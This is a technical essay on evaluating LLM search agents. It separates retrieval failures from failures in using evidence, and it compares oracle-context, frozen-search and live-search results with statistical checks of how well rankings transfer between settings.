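Kimi had retrieval gaps on about 15% of all questions and utilization gaps on 16%. It therefore found gold evidence on about 85% of questions and used it correctly on 81% of those. Perfect search would raise its score from 69% to about 81%, and perfect use of the evidence it already finds would raise it to about 85%. The estimate for perfect search is probably too high, because the questions on which search failed may also be harder to answer.

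### Runs that never produced an answer

Some runs ended without an answer because the agent ran out of time, turns or room in its context window. Liu, Zhu and colleagues count these as errors and sort them by the same rule as the rest. Excluding them lowers the share of retrieval gaps from 56.9% to 39.0% of Tongyi's errors and from 48.0% to 24.4% of Kimi's. DeepSeek had only about six unfinished runs, so its share must stay at roughly 50% or more. Kimi and DeepSeek therefore differ widely among runs that ended with an answer.

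The paper explains the fall in Tongyi's share of retrieval gaps by noting that its unfinished runs had often found gold documents. But removing such runs would raise that share. The published percentages imply that about 194 of Tongyi's 315 unfinished runs had found no gold document, compared with 32 of the 82 runs that ended in a wrong answer.

The other unfinished runs, about 121, count as utilization gaps and make up about 70% of Tongyi's total. Most of them failed because the agent filled its context window, 85% of which was search excerpts, and not because it misread the evidence. Removing old or duplicate excerpts might fix that, but a better writer wouldn't. An evaluator should therefore report unfinished runs as a third category.

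Dropping the questions that overflowed Tongyi's context creates a different problem, because the remaining questions are easier than the full set. The other five agents scored only 10.5% to 59.0% on the dropped questions.

### What counts as finding the evidence

Liu, Zhu and colleagues count an agent as having found the evidence if it found one gold document, even if it missed other documents that it needed to recognise the answer. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses the same loose rule, ruling out a retrieval failure if at least one retrieved memory is relevant.

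Liu, Zhu and colleagues partly deal with this by dividing each kind of gap in two.

| Class | What the agent found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directional retrieval gap | No evidence documents | 55–67% of each agent's retrieval gaps |
| Last-hop retrieval gap | Some evidence, but no gold documents | The rest of the retrieval gaps |
| Boundary utilization gap | Some of the gold documents | 43.2% of utilization gaps for gpt-oss-120b, 28.6% for Kimi |
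| True extraction failure | All the gold documents | 56.8% for gpt-oss-120b, 71.4% for Kimi |

These classes show how much the main result depends on what counts as finding the evidence. If it meant finding every gold document, the boundary cases would become retrieval gaps. Kimi's share would rise from 48% to about 63% and the other agents' shares would all be at least 65%, so Kimi would no longer be an exception.

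The strict rule is also flawed, because two gold documents may contain the same answer, and an agent then needs only one of them. A better rule would list the facts an answer needs and count the evidence as found once the agent has retrieved at least one source for each. *T-Search* (2026) measures recall over all the required passages, not just those containing the answer. It also checks for documents that would let an agent bypass the marked evidence, and excludes the affected questions. Otherwise, an agent that took another valid route would appear to have missed required evidence.

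The rule also counts documents that the agent never opened. The agents opened a median of one to three documents per question, so for some utilization gaps, the answer may have been in a part of the gold document that the excerpt left out.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) classifies this separately as selection failure. In one example, the correct answer was the mosque Taj-ul-Masajid. Three of the four gold pages appeared in the search results, but the agent instead opened parts of a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". In a synthesis failure from the same set, the agent opened a gold page containing the answer "Red" but answered "white". Under Liu, Zhu and colleagues' rule, both would count as utilization gaps, though only the second is clearly a failure of reading or reasoning.

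For a report, the evaluator can apply these classes to each missed checklist item instead of the whole run. If tracing has already linked the items to their sources, a program can check whether a source for each item never appeared, appeared but wasn't opened, or was opened. On the live web, someone also has to check for other pages that state the same fact.

### Would better search have helped?

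A retrieval gap shows that the agent lacked a gold document, but not that the document would have led it to the right answer. To test whether it would, Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared agents on the 366 questions for which some had found gold documents and others hadn't. The agents that found them answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2%. This comparison holds question difficulty fixed, and the 2.2% suggests that the agents rarely answered from memory.

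It doesn't fully separate search from the model's knowledge, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that already suspects the right answer can find the gold document by searching for that answer by name.

They also attribute retrieval gaps to the agents' queries rather than the retriever, because the share of gold documents found varied by 26 points between agents using the same retriever. That shows the agent's behaviour matters a great deal, but a better retriever might help too. In an earlier test on the same benchmark, changing the retriever raised GPT-4.1's score by about 21 points.

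To estimate the remaining loss, Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave the documents directly to GPT-4o. It scored 87.5% with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with the gold documents alone, while the six agents averaged 59.5% with search. The 28-point difference reflects both search and reading, because the model reading the documents changed along with the documents themselves. The comparison would be cleaner if each agent's own model read the documents. GPT-4.1 scored 93.49% when Chen and colleagues gave it the evidence documents, so 87.5% is not an upper limit.

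Some of the remaining errors might only be differences in wording. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the correct one, character by character, and classed 19.9% of Kimi's wrong answers as similar enough to differ only in format or punctuation, which they call "essentially a free loss". But their measure gives the years 1988 and 1998 a similarity of 0.75, which would put a wrong year in the same class. GPT-4o had also marked all these answers wrong, so someone should read a sample before treating them as correct.

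#### The open-web check

The open web has no list of gold documents, so Liu, Zhu and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the facts an agent gathered were together enough to answer the question. Four of the agents answered 200 BrowseComp questions using a commercial search service. Retrieval gaps made up 68% to 88% of their errors.

This supports the finding that search failures are common, but the higher share doesn't show that searching the web is harder. On the web, an agent had to gather sufficient evidence to avoid a retrieval gap, whereas in the fixed collection it needed only one gold document. The stricter rule alone would raise the share of retrieval gaps. The judge can also make mistakes that comparing identifiers avoids.

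### The swap test

Sorting errors into search and writing failures shows where they occurred, but not how much a different writer would have improved the results. To measure that, the evaluator can save the documents each agent found and give every set to every writer.

The two agents introduced at the start both covered 40% of a 100-item checklist. Agent A's searches found 50 of the facts, and agent B's found 80. The scores below are invented.

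| Documents | Writer A | Writer B | Writer A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by agent A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Found by agent B | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| Gain from B's documents | 16 | 10 | |

The original agents tied because writer A is better by an average of 13 points and B's documents are better by the same amount. Writer A's advantage is 16 points with one set of documents and 10 with the other. This 6-point difference is the interaction, and it means the value of a better writer depends on which documents it receives.

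The share of available facts that each writer reported is more informative here than an interaction in points. If each writer always reported a fixed share, the better writer's lead in points would still grow with the number of facts, so an interaction doesn't prove that the extra documents confused anyone. Writer A reported 80% of the facts in A's documents and 70% of those in B's, while writer B reported 60% and 50%, so both reported a smaller share of the facts in B's larger set.

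The interaction can also run the other way. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) found that a stronger answer-writing model helped the simplest retrieval system far more than the most elaborate one. The expected rise in retrieval quality from three separately measured improvements was 47%, but a system that combined them achieved 17%. An evaluator can't detect such effects from the two original agents' scores alone.

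Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, ran a swap test with small search agents. When the agent Search-R1 wrote answers from evidence that an untrained base model had collected, the F1 score was 3.50 points higher than for the base model's own answers. Overall, Search-R1 scored 39.29 and the base model scored 33.5. If the gain is on the same scale as these scores, changing only the writer closed about 60% of the gap.

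In these runs, other agents wrote from the evidence the base model had found, so the gains suggest that the base model wrote poorly from that evidence. They are weaker support for the interpretation in the paper's main text, that accuracy scores underestimate the base model's reasoning.

Even that is uncertain for two reasons. The new writer received the first agent's reasoning along with its documents, so it could have copied or corrected a nearly finished answer. Also, no agent wrote a new answer from its own saved record. All four agents tested as writers produced average gains, from 0.33 to 1.27 points, but some of that may come from reading the evidence a second time.

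A sound swap test therefore has four requirements:

1. Save the text exactly as the agent saw it, and keep excerpts separate from pages it opened.
2. Remove the agent's notes, reasoning and draft answers.
3. Have every writer start afresh from every set of documents, including those its own agent found.
4. Use the same prompt and document order for all writers, and repeat the runs.

Adding the oracle context as another set of documents shows how much each writer would gain from perfect retrieval. A set combining everything the agents found would show whether their searches complement each other.

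*MemTrace* (2026), a study of agents that retrieve from stored memories, diagnoses single failures with a version of the oracle-context test that takes fewer resources. When the retriever could reach the right memory but the agent still failed, the researchers supplied that memory directly. If the agent then succeeds, the problem was probably in selecting or presenting the evidence, but if it still fails, reasoning is the more likely cause.

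### Reading the agent's record

Neither method explains why an agent stopped early or settled on the wrong person. To find out, someone has to read the record or have a model read it.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,790 records and divided each into spans, stretches of work with one local purpose, such as checking a source. Two models flagged possible errors, and two human experts checked them against the record. A span counted as an error if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer.

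Experts found an error in only 2.9% of the spans in which the agent searched, 60.5% of those in which it chose between candidates, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that most errors were retrieval gaps, but both findings can be correct because Wang and colleagues don't count an unsuccessful search as an error. If an agent never finds the right page and then guesses, the failure is classified as a retrieval error under the document check and as a bad decision to guess under the span labels, so the two methods suggest different repairs.

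One of their examples shows what the labels add to a document check, which would reveal only whether the agent had retrieved the right page. The agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players and the referee. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues, then used the winner's first professional year to satisfy a condition about the loser. In later searches, it looked for evidence about the same match instead of considering others.

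The experts also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with a correct answer. Sorting only the wrong answers would miss these.

In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) label each failed run by the earliest stage at which its error became unrecoverable. The stages are exploration, tool use and synthesis, with a fourth label for runs that reached the length limit. GPT-4.1 and human experts assigned the labels on samples of 300 problems per benchmark. Exploration accounted for about 78% of failures on BrowseComp but only about 6% on GAIA, so a diagnosis from one set of questions may not apply to another.

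A single label gives simple totals, but "unrecoverable" is a claim about what would have happened next. The paper also doesn't report how often the annotators agreed. An evaluator could test some labels by restarting the agent several times from just after the point labeled unrecoverable. If the agent often recovers, the label is wrong.

#### Labels from a model alone

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 assign all the labels, using categories that people had built from sample records. On BrowseComp, the most common problem for both agents was ineffective queries. On another search benchmark, XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks. The method also works for reports. One report-writing agent drifted from the request in 51 of 100 tasks and another in only 7, a difference that a document check wouldn't have revealed.

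For MiroThinker-30B, the share of runs labelled error-free nearly matched the share of correct answers (17% and 17% on BrowseComp, 72% and 73% on XBench-DS). Yu and colleagues take this kind of agreement as support for their categories. But the experts in the span study found faults in over a third of successful runs, so the judge may have looked for a fault only when the answer was wrong.

Models are also poor at finding where a run first went wrong. Wang and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 of their labelled records. With a plain prompt, the models identified the first error in 10.3% to 15.7% of records. A procedure that tracked each claim and its support raised the best result to 24.1%, but only to 12.0% on the harder records. The models were better at finding errors anywhere in the record, with a best F1 score of 54.9%.

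### What each method costs

Checking the documents an agent found against a gold list takes almost no effort per run, so it suits comparisons of many agents or versions. Making the list takes far more work, over 400 hours for *BrowseComp-Plus*. That is hard to justify for a single test unless the evaluator needs a reference bundle anyway.

The swap test needs no gold list if the evaluator can already score the answers. Comparing two agents on 100 questions takes 400 new answers, or 2,000 with five repetitions. The test is worth running when the evaluator can replace the writer or the search component and wants to know which to replace first.

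Expert reading is by far the slowest method. The seven experts in the span study each spent over 300 hours, which works out to at least 45 minutes of expert time per record. At that rate, reading 50 failures would take about 38 hours. If half of them had the same cause, the 95% interval for that cause's share would run from about 36% to 64%. A sample of that size can reveal an unexpected fault, such as stopping too early, but it is too small to rank two agents that differ by a few points.

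The claim-tracking procedure used about 18,000 to 53,000 tokens per record, which is few enough to run it on every failure. Given its accuracy, it is more useful for choosing which records a person should read than for deciding what to repair.

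## Checking whether oracle results carry over to live search

Evaluators usually run an oracle test to make a decision about an agent that will search the live web, such as which writer to use. The test is a good guide only if the writer that does best with supplied sources also does best when the agent has to find them. Checking this requires running the same systems on the same questions in both settings, and the published comparisons that do so are small.

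### From supplied evidence to search

On *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.49% when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents to 35.42% when it had to search with the better retriever. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, fell from 83.25% to 10.36%. GPT-4.1 stayed ahead, but its lead grew from 10 points to 25.

Only about half of the 10-point gap comes from differences in how well the models read. For 50 questions, the evidence didn't fit in Qwen3-32B's context window. On the other 780, it got about 89% right, roughly five points behind GPT-4.1. An evaluator with only the oracle results might have picked Qwen3-32B to save money and ended up with an agent that answered less than a third as many questions correctly as GPT-4.1.

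Percentage points somewhat exaggerate how much the gap grew, because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, avoid this problem. GPT-4.1's odds were 2.9 times Qwen3-32B's with the evidence supplied and 4.7 times with search, so the gap grew by this measure too.

The table shows all ten agents in the main comparison. BM25 matches keywords, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings. The last two columns are for searches with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

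| Model | Closed-book (%) | With BM25 (%) | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Searches per question | Evidence documents found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 21.7 | 79.0 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 24.0 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.1 | 28.7 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 10.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 36.9 |
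| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 9.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 6.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

With the better retriever, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 35 points. In the oracle test it could have led by at most 6.5 points, because GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. A test with such high scores can't separate strong models. Oracle tests of report writing leave more room for differences in score, since no system scored above 40% in *DeepSynth-Eval*.

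GPT-5's lead may come from memory as well as search. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 were trained on BrowseComp, because both did much better than the other models when none were given documents.

### Each search depends on the last

One *BrowseComp-Plus* question asks for a publication that discusses cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal. The answer is a text about bread making, but the question doesn't mention bread. In live search, an agent has to guess possible subjects, search for them and read the results. Once it finds the right publication, it can look up the authors' jobs by name. In the oracle test, the prompt already contains the publication and the authors' staff pages, so the model only has to match them to the clues.

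These follow-up searches strongly affect how much evidence an agent finds. When Chen and colleagues submitted each whole question as a single query to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents on average. GPT-4.1 found 36.9% over several searches, and GPT-5 found 79.0%. Qwen3-32B found only 7.8%, about half of what a single search with the full question would have found. It searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions in its prompt to use the search tool.

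How long an agent keeps searching also depends on its settings. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to high increased its searches from 1.9 to 23.9 per question and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. The extra reasoning may also have improved its reading, so the additional searches may not account for the whole gain. An evaluator should run the oracle test at the effort setting the deployed agent will use.

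The models also saw less of each document in the search condition than in the oracle condition, because the search tool returned only the first 512 tokens. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose to 43.61% and Qwen3-32B's to 11.69%. The gap between them widened to 32 points, so the shortened documents don't explain why the gap was larger with search than with oracle documents.

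Sometimes the ranking of models in live search changes with the retrieval setup, so the oracle test has no single order to predict. With BM25, gpt-oss-20b at high effort scored 21.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 14.6%. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, they were nearly level, at 34.6% and 35.4%. When another model reranked the top 20 results, GPT-4.1 led with 47.1% to gpt-oss-20b's 40.2%. GPT-4.1 made far fewer searches, so it probably depended more on the quality of each list of results.

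### When every model gets the same passages

In October 2026, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* compared supplied and retrieved evidence on 50 questions about news articles. A program ran one search per question instead of letting the models search for themselves, so every model received the same ten passages.

| Model | Gold articles and 20 distractors (%) | Ten retrieved passages (%) |
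|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 44 |

The models ranked in the same order again, and the gap between best and worst doubled from 8 points to 16. None of the models wrote a query, so differences in search skill can't explain the wider gap. A gap that grows with search therefore doesn't by itself show that one model searches better. The top ten passages contained all the required facts for only 19% of questions, so the models may differ in how well they work with incomplete evidence. The increase could also be due to chance, because 8 and 16 points are only four and eight questions.

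The drop of 26 to 34 points overstates how much retrieval lowers scores, because the program had to search a much larger pool of 609 articles. The paper acknowledges this and reports another test where both conditions used the same 11 research papers. Five models' scores fell by only 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions were also different, so the equal pools may not fully explain the smaller drop. GPT-5 ranked fourth with the full papers and second with retrieved passages, but with 38 questions that change could easily be chance.

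### Commercial agents restricted to a survey's sources

Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial research agents on *DeepSynth-Eval*. They limited each agent to a list of the survey's references and to the survey's cutoff date, to stop it from using the survey itself. The table shows scores in percent on 39 of the 96 tasks.

| System | Overall | Content | Structure | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
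| OpenAI's research agent | 28.7 | 25.1 | 41.8 | 85.4 |
| Doubao's research agent (ByteDance) | 26.4 | 23.3 | 38.9 | 87.4 |
| An agent workflow using OpenAI's tools | 25.6 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 83.3 |

OpenAI's 28.7 is almost the same as the 28.3 that GPT-5.2 scored when it wrote in one pass from supplied summaries, but this comparison can't establish whether having to find the sources lowered the score. Limits on access and running time determined which 39 tasks the agents attempted, and GPT-5.2's scores on those tasks alone haven't been published. The products also have their own models, prompts and search tools, so the two scores don't come from the same model in two settings.

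The agents may not have read all the papers on their lists either. Zhang and colleagues found that reports often cited only some of them, and that some key papers never appeared. So a checklist item could be missing because the agent searched badly or because it wrote badly. The extra rules may also have made the agents more cautious. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as context and don't rank the agents against the writers in their main test.

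The two commercial products did much better on structure than on content, as GPT-5.2 had in one pass. The request includes the instructions about structure, so an agent can follow some of them without finding every paper. Structure scores may therefore carry over to live search better than content scores, but a proper test would need the same model in both settings.

### Frozen search as a halfway test

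An evaluator can also give every writer the same imperfect search results, which is a test partway between an oracle context and live search. The 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, a series of shared evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, included such a task. The organisers supplied a ranked list of passages for each question, and participants used it to write answers with citations. In another task, participants did their own retrieval from the same collection, so a team that entered the same writer in both could see what its own retrieval added. But with a fixed list, the writer still can't search again to fill gaps.

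Frozen search, which runs over stored web pages instead of the live web, lets an agent make follow-up searches. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a free search service of this kind, whose stored pages include about 87 million English pages collected in 2022. A second tool returns the stored text of any page, so a judge can check a citation against the version the agent read.

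Five systems each answered the same 1,000 questions twice, once with their usual commercial search service and once with the frozen one. The table shows the percentage of key points that their reports covered.

| System | Commercial search | Frozen search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
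| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Nine of the ten pairs of systems ranked in the same order with frozen and commercial search. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because the systems' scores ranged from about 5% to over 60%, and the two weakest systems weren't designed to write reports. OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace DeepSearch were almost eight points apart when using frozen search but practically tied when using commercial search.

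The frozen service also had an advantage because the key points came from pages in the same 2022 web crawl, which people had clicked on when searching for these questions. That may be why coverage rose for four of the five systems.

Averages carried over better than results on individual questions. For coverage, the stronger systems' scores on each question had a moderate to high correlation between the two settings. Citation support had the lowest correlation of the three kinds of measure. New search results can change both the claims a report makes and how well its sources support them. An evaluator should therefore check separately whether each metric carries over.

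#### RetroSearch and the live web

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, made a closer comparison with the live web. Their benchmark comes from the company FutureSearch and has 89 research tasks, such as finding a reliable figure or the original source of a claim. Its search tool, RetroSearch, works in four steps:

1. Send the agent's query to a live Google search service.
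2. Remove every result that isn't in a store of saved pages or another web archive.
3. Have a language model write a new snippet for each remaining page from its saved text.
4. Return the list in Google's usual format.

They ran 11 models twice per task in each setting, all within two months. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live | Frozen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
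| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

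Of the 55 pairs of models, 49 had the same order in the live and frozen settings, five switched, and one was tied in the frozen setting. Bosse and colleagues conclude that the rankings are comparable. That is true for the whole table, but much of the agreement comes from pairs such as o3 and Gemma 3, which any reasonable test would order correctly. Among the five models with the best live scores, only six of the ten pairs kept their order.

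The size of a model's lead in the frozen setting helps predict whether the lead will hold in live search. When two models' frozen scores differed by at least 0.05, the live order was the same for 41 of 42 pairs. In the one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without thinking) by 0.07 in the frozen setting but lost to it by 0.03 live. When the frozen scores were closer, the order was the same for only 8 of 12 pairs.

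With only two runs, some of these changes are probably noise, but the frozen setting also differs from the web in ways that could favour particular models. Bosse and colleagues point out that it is easier to predict the path to the right answer than the many paths to wrong ones. A store of saved pages may therefore lack misleading pages that an agent would find live, which makes the task easier. If the store lacks a page that the agent needs, the agent may fail on every run. Saved pages also never block the agent or go offline.

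RetroSearch is only partly frozen, because the order of its results still comes from a live search. If Google stops returning a page, the agent can no longer find it through search, even though RetroSearch still has the page's text stored. Two runs a year apart could therefore return different lists of results.

FutureSearch has since expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 lead its June 2026 leaderboard with scores of 0.553, 0.549 and 0.548, but the leaderboard doesn't include live scores. The changes in the 2025 comparison were much larger than the gaps between these three scores, so the leaderboard can't show which of the three would do best on the live web.

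### Does the size of the collection matter?

A frozen collection is far smaller than the web, and its builders have usually made sure it contains the answers. GPT-5 scored 59.9% on BrowseComp questions with Google's search service. With a frozen collection, it scored 55.9% using BM25 and 70.1% using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so frozen search can be harder or easier than live search, depending on the retriever.

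To check whether their collection was too small, Chen and colleagues added a large set of general web pages and repeated part of the test. This increased the collection from 100,195 documents to 9,771,311, or nearly 100 times as many. They conclude that a larger collection doesn't change the ranking of the agents and retrievers or their general level of performance. Their 2025 preprint mistakenly describes the new collection as roughly ten times as large. The 2026 version gives the same document counts without this error.

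The larger increase makes the test more demanding than the preprint suggests, but the results are less reassuring than the conclusion.

| Agent and retriever | Original collection (%) | Enlarged collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-32B, BM25 | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.49 | 5.42 |
| Search-R1-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 8.33 |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.36 | 7.11 |

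With BM25, Search-R1 led the other agent by three questions in the original collection and trailed it by six in the enlarged one, a reversal too small to mean much. More importantly, the better retriever raised Qwen3-32B's score by 6.9 points in the original collection but by only 1.7 in the enlarged one.

This happened partly because the added pages pushed evidence documents down the list. The share of the evidence in Qwen3-Embedding-8B's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's share rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because it could estimate more accurately which words are rare.

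Both agents were also the weakest in the main comparison, and neither averaged more than two searches per question. A stronger agent might recover by searching again, or it might find and follow more plausible wrong answers. Unlike the distractors in the original collection, the new pages weren't chosen to resemble the questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the collection's size matters for an agent like GPT-5.

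### A procedure for measuring transfer

An evaluator who wants to rely on an oracle test can check it on a sample of questions:

1. Choose at least eight or ten systems of similar quality, including the ones under consideration for use. Keep each system's model, effort setting and writing instructions the same in every condition.
2. Give every system the same questions with the oracle context, with frozen search and with live search. Use the same checklist and judge throughout.
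3. Run the live condition at least three times, on different days. Run all the systems on a question at about the same time.
4. Compare the order of the systems in each pair of conditions, separately for coverage, precision and citation support.
5. Calculate how uncertain that agreement is, and how well the live rankings agree with each other.

The frozen condition helps locate a problem. If the agents' order changes between the oracle context and frozen search, the cause is probably how they search or how they handle imperfect results. If it changes between frozen and live search, the cause is more likely the web or the search service.

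The same systems must be tested both with supplied papers and with live search. *TaxoBench* (2026), a benchmark for organising research papers into a classification scheme, tested seven commercial agents end to end, but tested 16 configurations of eight models when the papers were supplied. Both sets of results are useful, but they can't show whether a system that organises supplied papers well also does well when it has to search.

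#### Calculating the agreement

A common measure of rank agreement is Kendall's tau. If $C$ pairs of systems have the same order in both settings, $D$ pairs have opposite orders and there are $n$ systems,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no overall agreement. The RetroSearch comparison gives (49 − 5)/55 = 0.80 for all 11 models, but only (6 − 3)/10 = 0.30 for the top five.

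If oracle and live-search rankings were unrelated, two systems would still keep their order half the time, and three would do so one time in six. The results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, and for the three models on news questions, are therefore weak evidence that oracle rankings carry over. With five systems, at least nine of the ten pairs would keep their order by chance only about 4% of the time.

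The evaluator can use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in tau from the choice of questions. This means drawing questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each question's oracle and live scores together, then recalculating both rankings and tau. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the tau values give an approximate interval. Resampling the repeated runs as well makes the interval reflect variation between runs. The interval applies only to the systems tested, so the evaluator should also leave out one system at a time to see whether the result depends on any one of them.

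The same method can show which differences between systems are large enough to trust. FutureSearch uses it on a separate forecasting benchmark with 2,386 questions. The intervals for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overlap, but the difference between them on the same questions is statistically significant. The smaller difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra is not statistically significant. If the oracle test has no clear winner between two systems, a change in their order in live search isn't evidence that the test failed.

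#### Allowing for noisy live scores

Live rankings don't agree perfectly even with each other, which limits how well any other test can predict them. To measure this, the evaluator can calculate the correlation between the systems' scores in separate live runs, and do the same for repeated oracle runs. If $r_{OL}$ is the correlation between oracle and live scores, and $r_{OO}$ and $r_{LL}$ are the correlations between repeated runs within each setting, an estimate of the correlation without noise is

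$$r = \frac{r_{OL}}{\sqrt{r_{OO}\,r_{LL}}}$$

For example, suppose oracle and live scores have a correlation of 0.70, while the correlation between repeated runs is 0.95 for oracle scores and 0.80 for live scores. The corrected correlation is $0.70/\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.80}$, or about 0.80. All three correlations must use the same number of runs per score. The correction is unreliable with only a few systems, so the evaluator should also report the uncorrected correlation.

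If the corrected correlation is still low, the oracle test is measuring something different from what determines success in use, and more live runs won't help. If the correction makes a large difference, more live runs are worth paying for. Three live runs of ten systems on 200 questions would produce 6,000 answers. These would cost about $2,600 if every system cost as much as GPT-5, or about $13,300 if every system cost as much as Claude Opus 4, based on the prices Chen and colleagues paid in 2025 for frozen search with the better retriever. Any fees for live search would be extra.
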